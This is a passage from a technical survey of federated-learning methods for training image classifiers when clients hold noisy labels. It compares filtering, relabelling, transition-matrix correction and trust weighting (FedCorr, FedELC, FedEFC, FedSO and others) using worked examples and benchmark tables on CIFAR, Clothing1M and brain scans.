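Relabelling contributes less to FedCorr's accuracy than the method's name suggests. On evenly split CIFAR-10, with random labels on at least half of the images held by 80% of clients, FedAvg reached 72.0% and FedCorr 90.6%. Without label correction, FedCorr still reached 88.8%. Without the second stage's training on clean clients it reached 83.8%, and without the one-client-at-a-time tours, 72.7%. Most of the gain thus came from the order in which the clients trained and from the reliance on clean ones.

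FedELC, the method that Jiang, Xue and colleagues propose, adjusts labels by gradient descent. After 20 rounds of FedAvg, each client uploads the shared model's average loss on each of its classes, and the server fits a two-component mixture to these lists to find the noisy clients. Separate figures for each class are useful with uneven data, because a client with many hard classes has a high overall loss even if its labels are correct. Each noisy client then gives every image a soft label, a set of class probabilities that starts almost entirely on the recorded class. It adjusts the soft labels and the model together to minimise

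cross-entropy between prediction and soft label − 0.2·log s + 0.5·(entropy of the prediction),

where s is the share of the soft label that remains on the recorded class. The middle term holds the soft label near the recorded one, and the last term favours confident predictions. When local training ends, the client averages the soft label with the model's prediction to estimate the true class.

The small loss gap under pair flip also makes this method less effective. Suppose a cat is mislabelled "dog" and the model's probabilities stay fixed at those in the 40% example. Under symmetric noise, the soft label that minimises the combined loss is 92% cat. Under pair flip, it is only 51% cat, so the correction stops about halfway.

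All these methods send something to the server besides the usual model:

| Method | Extra upload | What the server can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | A second network, if clients share both | Nothing of a new kind, but traffic doubles |
| FedDiv | Six numbers | An estimate of the client's noise rate |
| FedFixer | The number of selected samples | Roughly how many labels look clean |
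| FedRN | Training accuracy and one prediction | Label quality and similarity to other clients |
| RFL | One centroid per class | The average features of each class |
| FedCorr | One LID score | Label quality |
| FedELC | One average loss per class | Which classes the shared model fits badly |

RFL reveals the most about clients' data. If a client has only one image of a class, the class centroid is that image's feature vector, and Xu and colleagues warn that somebody could use centroids to reconstruct information about the raw data. FedRN's upload is small, but its server sends individual clients' models to other clients, whereas clients in FedAvg see only the average.

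### Results under asymmetric noise

The FedRN and FedELC papers both report tests on pair flip. As in FNBench, both divide CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, train ten clients per round and increase the noise rate from 0 to 40% across the clients. The FedRN tests include the "pathological" split with two blocks of images per client. The table shows accuracy in percent for the FedRN tests and class-averaged recall for the FedELC tests. These two measures are nearly the same on this test set.

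| Method | Two blocks (FedRN tests) | Dirichlet 0.5 (FedRN tests) | Dirichlet 1.0 (FedELC tests) | Dirichlet 0.5 (FedELC tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.1 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 64.7 |
| Co-teaching | 62.5 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 64.5 |
| RFL | 55.5 | 74.0 | 61.8 | 42.9 |
| FedRN, one neighbour | 67.5 | 80.1 | 67.2 | 40.3 |
| FedELC | not tested | not tested | 77.0 | 74.7 |

In the FedRN paper's tests, FedRN comes close to a perfect filter, which trains on exactly the correctly labelled images and reached 69.1% accuracy with two blocks per client and 81.8% with the Dirichlet split. In the FedELC paper's tests, however, FedRN falls 24 points below plain FedAvg on a nominally identical split.

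The length of the warm-up may explain much of this, because a poorly trained model gives high losses to many correct labels. Kim and colleagues trained a small network for 500 rounds and began to filter after 100, when an average client had taken part in ten rounds. In the FedELC tests, a ResNet-18 was trained for 120 rounds and FedRN's filter started after 24, when an average client had taken part in two or three. No experiment varies the warm-up alone, so the different networks could also be responsible.

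FedELC gains less than 1 point over FedAvg in the milder split and 10 points in the more uneven one. Relabelling probably accounts for little of the larger gain. FedNoRo, which finds noisy clients in the same way but does not correct their labels, reached 72.8% in the more uneven split, 8 points above FedAvg. Both methods compensate for each client's class prior during training so that locally common classes don't dominate, which would help even with perfect labels.

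With 100 classes, the results differ more. On CIFAR-100 with 20 blocks per client, Kim and colleagues report 34.9% for FedAvg and 47.6% for FedRN. In the FedELC tests with a Dirichlet 1.0 split, recall was 41.5% for FedAvg, 43.8% for FedELC, 27.8% for FedRN and only 9.0% for RFL. RFL's low recall is not surprising, because each client has about five images per class from which to compute a centroid, and some of them are mislabelled. On Clothing1M, which Jiang and colleagues divided at random, each client has roughly 700 images per class. RFL reached 71.8% there, more than any of the other 18 methods they compared, including FedELC (71.6%) and FedAvg (69.3%).

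FedCorr and FedDiv have had mixed results in later papers. In the FLR experiments with asymmetric noise, FedCorr beat FedAvg by about 8 points. Kang, Hu and Li (2026), in *FedLID*, found that both methods did far worse than FedAvg when the label errors were more realistic. To create these errors, they trained a network on correct labels, found the five classes it was most likely to confuse with each image's true class, and used one of them as the wrong label. With 20% such errors and a Dirichlet 0.5 split of CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, FedAvg reached 65.2%, FedCorr 36.9% and FedDiv 36.2%. On the milder human labels of CIFAR-10N, about 9% of which are wrong, FedAvg reached 72.7%, FedCorr 43.0% and FedDiv 13.3%.

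Kang and colleagues blame the reliance on losses, which vary between clients with different classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because both methods easily beat FedAvg on uneven data in their own papers. FedCorr and FedDiv also fell far behind FedAvg in Kang and colleagues' test with symmetric noise (30.9% and 47.3% against 68.7%), so asymmetric noise isn't the obvious cause either. Training lasted only 120 rounds, with one local pass per round, whereas FedDiv's original CIFAR-10 experiments ran for 950 rounds. Both methods seem to need a well-trained model before their corrections do more good than harm. On CIFAR-100 with 20% confusable errors, by contrast, FedCorr was 2 to 4 points better than FedAvg.

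### Correct samples that look wrong

*FedRG* (2026) identifies two failures of the small-loss rule. The filter discards hard samples with correct labels because their loss stays high, and it keeps mislabelled samples that the model has memorised because their loss is low.

Uneven data makes the first failure much more common, because correctly labelled samples of a class that is rare at a client look like errors. Suppose a client has 475 dogs and 25 cats, all correctly labelled, and its model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for dogs and 0.2 for cats. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so a mixture model fitted to them will put the cats in the noisy group. If the model gives the cats a 0.8 probability of being dogs, a relabelling step with a confidence threshold of 0.75 turns all 25 into "dogs", which creates one-sided asymmetric noise at a client that had none. If the client is one of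 the few with any cats, the shared model loses examples that it can't get elsewhere.

Dropping the cats instead also biases the model. If a federation has equal numbers of cat and dog images, and its filters keep 90% of the dogs but 45% of the cats, dogs outnumber cats two to one in training. The model then predicts "cat" only when, based on the original data, an image is more than twice as likely to be a cat as a dog.

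In Ji and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and an uneven split, FedAvg reached 89.8% accuracy. FedCorr reached only 81.1% and RFL 83.8%, because both "corrected" labels that were already right. FedFixer, which uses a lenient rule, matched FedAvg at 89.8%. When the correctly labelled data was evenly split, FedCorr was slightly better than FedAvg. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) also found that label correction introduced a few errors at clean clients.

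A client can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each recorded label. In the earlier example of one-sided errors, a single mixture separated dogs from cats. Among only the images labelled "dog", real dogs have losses near 0 and mislabelled cats have losses of 0.92, so the two are easy to tell apart. The images labelled "cat" all have correct labels, but a mixture would still split them into two groups.

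Separate thresholds for each class don't help when annotators confuse the classes in both directions. If they swap cats and dogs 40% of the time, images correctly labelled "dog" have a loss of 0.51 and those wrongly labelled "dog" have a loss of 0.92, so the gap is as small as before. Separate thresholds also need more data. A two-component mixture has five parameters to estimate, but a client with 500 images has only 50 per class on average, and perhaps two or three in each of its rare classes.

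### Models that confirm their own mistakes

Confirmation bias here means that a model trained on wrong labels judges those labels to be correct. In the pair-flip example, a cat mislabelled "dog" has a loss of 0.92. Once the model has memorised the label and gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11, which is lower than the loss for most correct labels. Relabelling reinforces this bias because the model's mistake becomes the recorded label.

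A filter can make this worse, as the sweaters in Clothing1M show. Sellers' keywords labelled about 62% of them "knitwear" and 26% "sweater". A model that has learned these proportions gives the wrong label, "knitwear", a loss of 0.48 and the correct one 1.35, so the small-loss rule removes the correct labels before the "knitwear" ones. Once the correct labels are gone, 84% of those that remain are "knitwear". A model retrained on them would predict "knitwear" with a confidence above FedDiv's 75% threshold, which the original 62% did not reach, and the true sweaters would be relabelled as knitwear.

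Confidence thresholds therefore don't protect against systematic errors, and they can block useful corrections. At 40% noise of either kind, a model that has learned the label probabilities is at most 60% confident about any clear image. It would relabel nothing at a threshold of 75%, even though its top prediction is always right.

The usual protection against confirmation bias is agreement between models, which Co-teaching, FedFixer, FedRN and FedDiv all use in some form. It clearly helps against random errors. Without its agreement check, FedDiv's accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 82.8%. Removing FedFixer's personalised model had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 59.0% to 34.4% in a test where all clients had noisy labels. But two models can catch each other's errors only if they make different ones. If annotators everywhere mistake the same breed of cat for a dog, each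 client's model learns the mistake, and a neighbour's model will agree with the wrong label. A server with some trusted data could train a benchmark model on it to provide an independent check.

Another way to check suspect labels is to rely on clean clients. FedCorr does this in its second stage, and *FedSIR* (2026) relabels samples using class features taken from clean clients. This fails if there are no clean clients, a case Ji and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 by giving every client random labels on 50 to 100% of its images. On uneven data, FedAvg reached 28.8%, FedCorr 45.4% and FedFixer 59.0%. When only about half of the clients were noisy, and less severely, FedCorr and FedFixer performed about equally well, at 87.6% and 87.8%. FedFixer can therefore work without a clean client, but random labels leave the true class as the most common label even at these rates. Pair flip at a similar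 rate would make a wrong label the most common one in every class, so FedFixer would have no correct majority to find.

Kang and colleagues' own method, FedLID, does not use losses. It computes each sample's LID from the network's internal features, using the 40 nearest neighbours in a batch of 128. In their experiments with confusable errors on MNIST, the average LID of correctly labelled samples fell and stayed low, while that of mislabelled samples fell and later rose again. This happened with both even and uneven data. FedLID therefore divides each sample's current LID by its lowest value so far, and relabels samples with an unusually high ratio using the shared model's predictions. Each client uploads only its model.

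The signal looks promising, but FedLID makes limited use of it. Its cut-off is three standard deviations from the batch average, which the paper justifies as conventional. In any batch, at most 10% of the samples can lie that far out on one side, but 20 to 40% of the labels were wrong. For the other samples, FedLID adds a credibility score to the loss, but this has no effect on training if the client treats the score as a constant. On CIFAR-10 with 20% confusable errors, FedLID reached 66.4% accuracy against FedAvg's 65.2%, and with 40% errors it reached 56.9% against 56.8%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

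## Estimating each client's pattern of label errors

If a client knew that its staff label 40% of cats as dogs, it could correct for this in the loss without finding out which pictures were mislabeled. The correction requires the client's noise transition matrix, T_k(j|c), which gives the probability that client k labels an example of true class c as class j. The matrix is simple to use but hard to estimate from noisy labels, and a client may have only a few hundred of them.

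### Forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, proposed a method called forward correction. The model predicts the true class as usual. Before computing the loss, the client pushes these predictions through the matrix, which turns them into probabilities for the recorded label:

probability of label j = Σ_c T(j|c)·p(c),

where p(c) is the model's probability for true class c. The loss is minus the logarithm of this value for the label in the data.

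Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs and every dog correctly, and the model gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog. The probability that the picture is labeled "dog" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the recorded label is "dog", the loss computed from this probability is 0.78, compared with 2.30 under ordinary cross-entropy. The size of the gradient raising the dog score falls from 0.90 to 0.12.

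A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy on many clear pictures of cats, 60% of them labelled "cat", learns to give such pictures a cat probability of 0.6. With the correction, the model can predict a probability of 1, because 0.6 × 1 matches the share of "cat" labels. The threshold for ambiguous pictures also returns to 0.5. Patrini and colleagues proved that, given the right matrix and unlimited data, minimizing the corrected loss produces the same model as ordinary training on correct labels.

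The proof requires only that the matrix is invertible, so the correct label need not be the most common one. A client that knows its matrix can therefore recover even classes past the reversal point, unless the labels no longer distinguish the classes, for example because annotators swap cats and dogs exactly half the time.

The table shows accuracy in percent from the centralised experiments in the same paper. The CIFAR-10 errors, such as trucks labelled as automobiles, affect five of the ten classes. The CIFAR-100 experiments simulate annotators' errors by moving labels to the next class in a group of five related ones.

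| Data and noise rate | No correction | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

The CIFAR-100 network reached 68.5% accuracy when trained with correct labels, so using the true matrix recovered practically all the accuracy lost to 60% noise, while using the estimated matrix recovered none.

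An alternative, backward correction, multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. In the cat example, a "cat" label then has the loss 1.67·L(cat) − 0.67·L(dog), where L is the ordinary loss for each class, and a "dog" label keeps L(dog). Over many cats, this averages to exactly L(cat). But for the picture with a cat probability of 0.9, the loss is −1.36 if the label is "cat" and 2.30 if it is "dog", so individual samples push the model strongly in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, backward correction with the true matrix reached only 36.8% accuracy.

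Forward correction does not prevent memorisation. For a cat mislabelled "dog", the corrected loss is 0.92 if the model predicts "cat" with certainty and 0 if it predicts "dog" with certainty, so a network with enough capacity can still lower its loss by fitting the wrong label. Peng and colleagues explain this by showing that a training step with forward correction is the same as a step towards a soft label, which the client gets by combining the model's own prediction with the matrix. Once the model has memorised a wrong label, the soft label matches that wrong label.

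### When noisy labels reveal the matrix

Noisy labels alone rarely determine the matrix, just as they rarely determine the error rates for two classes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) also concludes that an estimator needs a further assumption.

Patrini and colleagues assume that every class has "perfect examples", images that certainly belong to it, which later papers call anchor points. The label probabilities for a perfect cat image are the cat row of the matrix. To find a perfect cat image, they train a network on the noisy labels and take the image with the highest predicted probability of the label "cat". If the network gives that image 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", those figures become the cat row. In most of their experiments, they took the image at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the highest.

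This search can pick the wrong image even when perfect examples exist. The image most likely to have the label "cat" is a clear cat only if annotators use that label more often for cats than for any other class, so the diagonal entry must be the largest in its column. With two classes, this holds whenever the error rates sum to less than 1. *Dual T* (2020) notes that the method's proof covers only that case.

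The condition explains the collapse on CIFAR-100. At 60% noise, each label is given to 40% of the images in its own class and 60% of those in the class before it in the group. The search therefore always picks an image from the previous class, so every row of the estimate is wrong, and would be with any amount of data. Patrini and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for their estimator. That may well explain the small gain at 20% noise.

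The column condition can also hold for a class past the reversal point. In Clothing1M, sellers' keywords give only 26% of true sweaters the label "sweater". If every other type of garment gets that label at a lower rate, the images most likely to be labeled "sweater" are still sweaters. The method could then find the right row, which a filter that follows the majority label could not do.

Other assumptions can replace perfect examples. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives conditions under which a network can learn the matrix together with the classifier. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) builds on another line of work, which uses a theorem by Kruskal. Roughly, three independent labels for each image are enough to estimate the matrix, because annotators' reliability can be inferred from how they agree with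 each other. A client with only one label per image can't use this approach.

Trusted labels make it possible to compute the matrix directly, but an accurate matrix may help less with real errors than with artificial ones. For Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues computed the matrix from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a hand-corrected label. Forward correction then raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. The gain may be small partly because one matrix can't describe errors that depend on the image.

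Even when the assumption is valid, clients with little data get rough estimates. The matrix has 90 free entries for ten classes and 9,900 for 100 classes. If a client's annotators mislabel 30% of cats on average, and the client has 50 images that it knows show cats, the rate it measures will typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points. With five images, it will be off by about 20. In practice the client also has to guess the true classes, which adds error.

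### One matrix per client

Clients could estimate one common matrix from much more data, but that matrix would be wrong for clients with different labelling habits. Say one client labels 40% of its cats as dogs, another makes no mistakes, and they hold equally many cats. The common matrix then has a flip rate of 20%. If the first client uses it for forward correction, the model learns a cat probability of 0.75 for clear cats instead of 1. If the second client uses it, it overcorrects, and the model learns 0.75 for a blurry picture that is a cat with probability 0.6.

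*FedEFC* (Yu, Ahn and Kang, 2025) therefore lets each client estimate its own matrix, using the shared model as a guide to the true classes. The method has two phases.

In the first phase, the clients train with plain FedAvg. In each round, the participating clients also report how often the shared model agrees with their recorded labels, and the server averages these figures. The server ends the phase when the average has not reached a new high for six rounds (three on MNIST), to try to stop before the model starts to memorise wrong labels.

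In the second phase, each participating client does the following in every round:

1. For each class, it computes a threshold, which is the average probability that the shared model gives to that class among the images labelled with it. Classes that the model finds hard thus get lower thresholds.
2. It takes the model's top prediction for each image as the true class if the probability reaches that class's threshold, and ignores the image otherwise.
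3. It counts the images with each combination of presumed true class and recorded label.
4. It turns the counts into a transition matrix and trains with forward correction.

Suppose a client counts 100 presumed cats, 60 labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog", and 20 presumed dogs, all labelled "dog". The probability that it labels a cat as a dog is 40/100 = 0.40. The formula for this step in the FedEFC paper divides by a different total, the number of images with the same recorded label, which gives 40/60 = 0.67. That is the probability that an image labelled "dog" shows a cat, and forward correction with it would overcorrect badly. The paper's theorem requires the first quantity, so the formula may be a misprint, but anybody who reimplements the method should divide by the count for the presumed true class:

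T_k(j|c) = (images counted as class c with label j) / (all images counted as class c).

Yu and colleagues tested FedEFC with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They corrupted the labels before dividing the data, so all clients shared one error pattern. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the labels are wrong, mostly switched to one or two other classes. Ordinary forward correction estimates its matrix from predicted probabilities, as Patrini and colleagues do. In settings where a client is less likely to hold a given class, that class is also divided more unevenly among the clients that hold it.

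| Chance that a client holds a class | FedAvg, correct labels | FedAvg | Forward correction | FedEFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.7 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| 50% | 88.9 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 86.8 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70.8 | 70.6 |

Counting works better than using probabilities when clients hold most classes, but it has no advantage in the most uneven split, where many classes have few or no examples to count. Ordinary forward correction was also slightly ahead in that split on CIFAR-100, at 52.0% against 50.6%.

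With 40% noise and the middle split, FedEFC did worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain because MNIST is a much easier dataset. FedEFC reached 85.9% on CIFAR-10, where the next best method reached 66.2%, but only 71.4% on MNIST, where all the other methods scored between 66% and 70%. Scores that low on MNIST suggest that a few classes were past the reversal point. FedEFC can't repair such classes because it treats the model's predictions as the true labels, and those predictions would be reversed too. The CIFAR-10 labels may have had a milder error pattern at the same overall rate.

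The stopping rule is the weakest part of the method. It measures agreement with the recorded labels, which keeps rising if the model memorises them. Peng and colleagues reran FedEFC with 20 clients that all took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, the first phase ended between rounds 150 and 197 of 200, which left little time for correction. FedEFC's final accuracy was 66.1%, below FedAvg's 72.8%, although it had averaged 78.1% over its best ten rounds. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a different tenth of the clients reported in each round, so the average fluctuated more and six rounds without a new high were more likely.

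Stopping training too late also spoils the matrix. If the model has memorised the label "dog" for an image of a cat, the client counts the image as a correctly labelled dog. The more wrong labels the model has memorised, the fewer errors the matrix shows. FedAvg models memorise wrong labels from all the clients they train on, although Yu and colleagues argue that the shared model is safe to use because it isn't tied to any single client's data.

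### Matrices for single images and for suspect labels

*Federated Learning with Instance-Dependent Noisy Label* (Wang, Bian and Xu, 2023) introduces FedBeat, which handles errors that depend on the particular image by training a network to output a separate matrix for each image. Training this network requires images with presumed true classes. After 15 rounds of FedAvg, the server sends the clients the average model and a measure of how much the clients' models vary around it. Each client uses these to draw ten random models, averages their predictions and keeps the images for which the averaged prediction is at least 65% confident. The clients then jointly train the matrix network to predict each image's recorded label from its presumed class. Finally, they use the network's matrices for forward correction.

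On an uneven split of CIFAR-10 among ten clients, FedBeat raised accuracy from 61.4% to 72.6% with 30% image-dependent noise and from 47.6% to 58.4% with 50%. Because the clients share the matrix network, the matrices vary with the image but not with the client's labeling habits. The training images are also a biased sample, because the models are confident about clear pictures, while annotators make most of their mistakes on unclear ones.

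The confidence threshold can fail on harder data. When Peng and colleagues ran FedBeat on brain scans with five types of bleeding, only 1 to 2% of the 47,672 training images passed the threshold, and average recall across the classes fell to 21.5%, about the level of random guessing.

*FedRG* applies forward correction only to suspect labels. The clients first train a network without labels. Each client then clusters its images by their features and records how the images with each label are distributed over the clusters. An image labelled "dog" is suspect if its cluster contains few other images with that label. All samples contribute to a symmetric cross-entropy loss, and the suspect ones also contribute to a forward-corrected loss. Each client learns the correction matrix as an extra layer, which it does not share.

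On a very uneven split of CIFAR-10 with 40% pair-flip label noise, FedRG reached 61.5% accuracy when each client had its own error pattern and 64.9% when all clients shared one. FedAvg reached about 44% in both cases. Removing the matrix clearly lowered FedRG's performance, and averaging the matrix over the clients also lowered performance.

Clusters avoid relying on labels the model has memorised, but pair flip makes them less informative too. If annotators swap cats and dogs 40% of the time and the clusters separate the two perfectly, 60% of the images labelled "dog" lie in the dog cluster and 40% in the cat cluster. A cat mislabelled "dog" therefore shares its cluster with many others that have the same wrong label. FedRG updates its record using only the labels it classifies as clean, which should widen the gap between the two percentages if the first selection is good enough.

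### Second opinions from models that never saw the label

FedSO, the method of Peng and colleagues, judges every label with a model that has not trained on it, and then takes the client's habits into account. It works as follows:

1. Each client splits its data into two halves, A and B, and keeps copies of the same image together.
2. The clients train two teacher models with FedAvg, one on all the A halves and one on all the B halves. Both start from a network pretrained without labels. Each teacher then predicts the classes of the images in the other half.
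3. Each client estimates its own class prior and transition matrix from these predictions and its recorded labels.
4. It computes the trust in each label, which is the probability that the label is correct.
5. The clients train the final model with FedAvg on all their data and multiply each sample's symmetric cross-entropy loss by its trust.

A teacher still trains on wrong labels from other images, but because clients make different labelling errors, it mostly learns what the classes look like. It can't have memorised the label it is used to check.

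Bayes' rule turns the prediction into trust. Let q(c) be the teacher's probability for class c and m(c) its average probability for that class over many images. For an image with recorded label j at client k,

trust = a(j) / Σ_c a(c), where a(c) = q(c)/m(c) · π_k(c) · T_k(j|c).

Dividing by m(c) removes the class mix that the teacher learned from the whole federation, and multiplying by π_k(c) applies the client's own mix. The rule assumes that a client's label errors depend only on the true class and that examples of each class look the same at every client.

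Suppose the teacher gives an image labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog. At a client that holds equal numbers of cats and dogs and swaps their labels 40% of the time, a(cat) is proportional to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and a(dog) to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the trust is 0.18/0.46 = 0.39. The table also shows a careful client and two clients that hold few cats, with m the same for both classes.

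| Client | Half of its images are cats | One in ten is a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps cats and dogs 40% of the time | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Swaps them 2% of the time | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The careful client's label outweighs the teacher's doubts, because a dog would rarely end up as a "cat" there.

Trust also depends on how many wrong classes the client's errors are spread across. If a client with 100 equally common classes mislabels 40% of its images and spreads the errors evenly, each particular mistake is so unlikely that a label with a teacher probability of only 0.05 still has a trust of 0.89. If the client instead has a single wrong target for each class, and the teacher gives the remaining 0.95 probability to the class that the client mislabels as this one, the trust is 0.07.

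The same calculation goes wrong if the teacher has trained on the label. Suppose the teacher has memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.9. At the client with evenly spread errors, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.999. The rule counts the prediction as evidence about the image, when the prediction just reproduces the memorised label.

### Fitting the prior and the matrix

The true classes are unknown, so the client fits π_k and T_k by expectation-maximisation. It starts with equal class shares and a standard matrix, in which half of each class is labelled correctly and the rest is spread evenly across the other classes. It uses these values to compute the probability of each true class for every image, by the same rule as for trust. It then sums these probabilities to get new class shares and flip rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

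To steady the estimates, the client adds imaginary samples that follow the standard matrix. If it has an estimated 50 cats, 20 of them labelled "dog", the raw flip rate is 0.40. Adding five imaginary cats lowers the estimate to 0.37, and adding 25 lowers it to 0.29. Each client chooses how many to add by testing which fit best predicts held-out recorded labels, and it can also use the standard matrix alone. The client judges each label using estimates made without that label.

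The fit also forces every diagonal entry to be at least 0.5. This constraint rules out solutions in which two classes are swapped. Together with the outside evidence from the teachers, it provides the assumption that is missing when only noisy labels are available. But it also prevents FedSO from representing classes whose labels are mostly wrong, which make up a quarter of the classes in CIFAR-100N.

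The teachers' predictions should describe true classes, yet the teachers train on noisy labels. Peng and colleagues analysed a teacher that has learned the noisy label probabilities exactly, assuming balanced classes and evenly spread pooled errors. The trust calculated from its predictions lies between the client's average share of correct labels for that class and the correct value, so it differs from the average in the right direction but by too little. The teachers they actually trained did better, with confidence that matched accuracy on the true classes to within about 3 to 5 percentage points, although nothing in the training aims at that. Networks trained for a long time tend to be overconfident, which may have happened to offset the confidence lost to label noise. All the synthetic tests used a noise rate of 40%, so it is unclear whether the match holds at other rates.

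Even perfect trust values would not remove all the bias from asymmetric noise. Peng and colleagues prove that training with the correct trust values is equivalent, on average, to training only on the correctly labelled samples. This is equivalent to training on clean data if every class loses the same share of its labels. But if annotators label 40% of cats as dogs and no dogs as cats, the correctly labelled samples contain too few cats. The model then predicts "cat" only when the true probability of a cat is above 0.63. Without any correction, this threshold would be even higher, at 0.83, while forward correction with the right matrix would restore it to 0.5.

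### What each step contributes

Peng and colleagues tested these steps on their CIFAR benchmark with different wrong classes at each client, a setup they call the noise spectrum. For each client, a random draw sets how many wrong classes each true class can be given, and it is more likely to produce one wrong class or nearly all classes than a number in between. Even so, only one of the 20 clients has a single wrong class per true class on CIFAR-100, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

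The table compares ways of weighting the CIFAR-100 labels, using the same teachers and the same training of the final model for each. A weighting "accepts" a label if it gives that label a trust of at least 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Weight of each label | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 0 | 62.41 |
| Prediction of the teacher that trained on it | 25.2 | 19.4 | 64.96 |
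| The same, with Bayes' rule | 96.7 | 0.0 | 63.30 |
| Prediction of the other teacher | 0.1 | 70.9 | 61.41 |
| The same, with Bayes' rule (FedSO) | 8.4 | 11.7 | 68.03 |

The other teacher's prediction rejects almost every wrong label but also most of the correct ones, because it seldom gives any one of the 100 classes a high probability. Using it to weight the labels gives slightly lower accuracy than using no weights. Applying Bayes' rule to it recovers the correct labels and adds 6.6 points. When the same rule is applied to the teacher that trained on the labels, it accepts nearly every label and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10 but the gaps are smaller, with FedSO at 87.84% and the other four versions between 82.14% and 86.23%.

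By the last round, the CIFAR-100 model with equal weights had memorised 41.1% of the wrong labels. With the other teacher's raw predictions, it had memorised 1.2% but learned only 73.3% of the correctly labelled samples. FedSO's model had memorised 5.5% and learned 94.7%.

Relabelling works less well than weighting. When clients replaced every label with a trust below 0.5 with the most likely class, accuracy fell by 3.81 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.52 on CIFAR-10. Dropping those labels lowered accuracy by only 0.99 and 0.52 points. To relabel an image, a client has to know which other class is right, and an evenly spread matrix doesn't show which one.

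Giving each client its own matrix helps surprisingly little. Using one matrix for all clients, while each kept its own class prior, lowered accuracy by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. Using one class prior for all, with separate matrices, lowered it by 0.78 and 1.06 points. So on uneven data, knowing which classes a client holds helped more than knowing how it mislabels them, even in a benchmark designed around different labelling habits. The matrices mattered more for clients with a single target per class, where using a common matrix increased the share of total weight on wrong labels by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.8 at the other clients.

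The loss function also contributes to the accuracy gain. On CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy reached 71.6% accuracy without trust and 84.9% with it. Symmetric cross-entropy reached 82.1% without trust and 87.8% with it.

### Mistakes that clients share

Other clients are most useful for judging a client's labels when they make different mistakes. To test the opposite case, Peng and colleagues gave all clients the same ranking of wrong targets for each class. They kept the data split, the affected images and each client's number of targets unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the teachers agreed with 11.2% of the wrong labels, up from 4.7%, and wrong labels received 12.4% of the total weight, up from 6.9%. FedSO's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 87.3%, while the accuracy of a model trained without trust fell from 82.1% to 80.0%. On CIFAR-100, FedSO's accuracy did not change, but most clients spread their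 errors so widely that a common ranking makes little difference.

This was a fairly mild test, and each result comes from a single training run. If the clients were equally large, about 24% of the images in a class in the CIFAR-10 version would have the most common wrong label, and 60% would have the correct one. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a shared mistake comes close to a majority.

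Human errors are harder to detect than synthetic ones. The standard measure of detection is the chance that a random correct label gets more trust than a random wrong one. It was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100 with synthetic errors, but 94.4% and 88.9% with the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. FedSO's accuracy was also lower with the human labels, at 83.5% and 61.4%, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same. On CIFAR-100N its trust values were generally too high. The teachers learn some of the mistakes that annotators make at every client. Peng and colleagues add that a model that judges labels by the images can't distinguish a labelling convention from an error. If all hospitals in a federation apply a diagnosis too broadly, the teachers will too.

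Rare classes are another weak point. On the brain scans, FedSO found only 5.2% of epidural bleeds, compared with 9.6% for the strongest competing method, though FedSO did better on the other four types. Epidural bleeds make up 1,139 of the 47,672 training images. When 40% of all labels are wrong and the errors are spread about evenly across the other classes, roughly seven in eight "epidural" labels belong to some other type. It is reasonable to place little trust in these labels, but doing so leaves the model with little to learn the class from.

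Small clients caused fewer problems than expected, given the number of matrix entries to estimate. With CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, the smallest held 116 images, and wrong labels received 10.1% of the total weight, compared with 7.1% with 20 clients. The imaginary samples probably help by keeping the estimated matrix close to the standard one when a client has little data.

FedSO needs considerably more training than FedAvg. The two teachers add 120 rounds of communication, or 40 if each is trained for 20 rounds, which gave equally good results. Pretraining without labels takes another 100 rounds on the CIFAR datasets. The matrices, class priors and individual trust values stay with the clients. Each client uploads models, a few numbers for calibrating the teachers, the teachers' average prediction for each class, and the sum of its trust values. The server can roughly infer the client's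 class mix from the average predictions, and it can estimate the share of the client's labels that are correct by dividing the sum of trust values by the number of samples.

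## Giving noisy clients less weight on the server

The server can also act against wrong labels when it averages the models, by giving less weight to clients whose labels seem unreliable. It multiplies each client's usual weight n_k by a reliability score r_k between 0 and 1:

θ_new = Σ_k n_k·r_k·θ_k / Σ_k n_k·r_k

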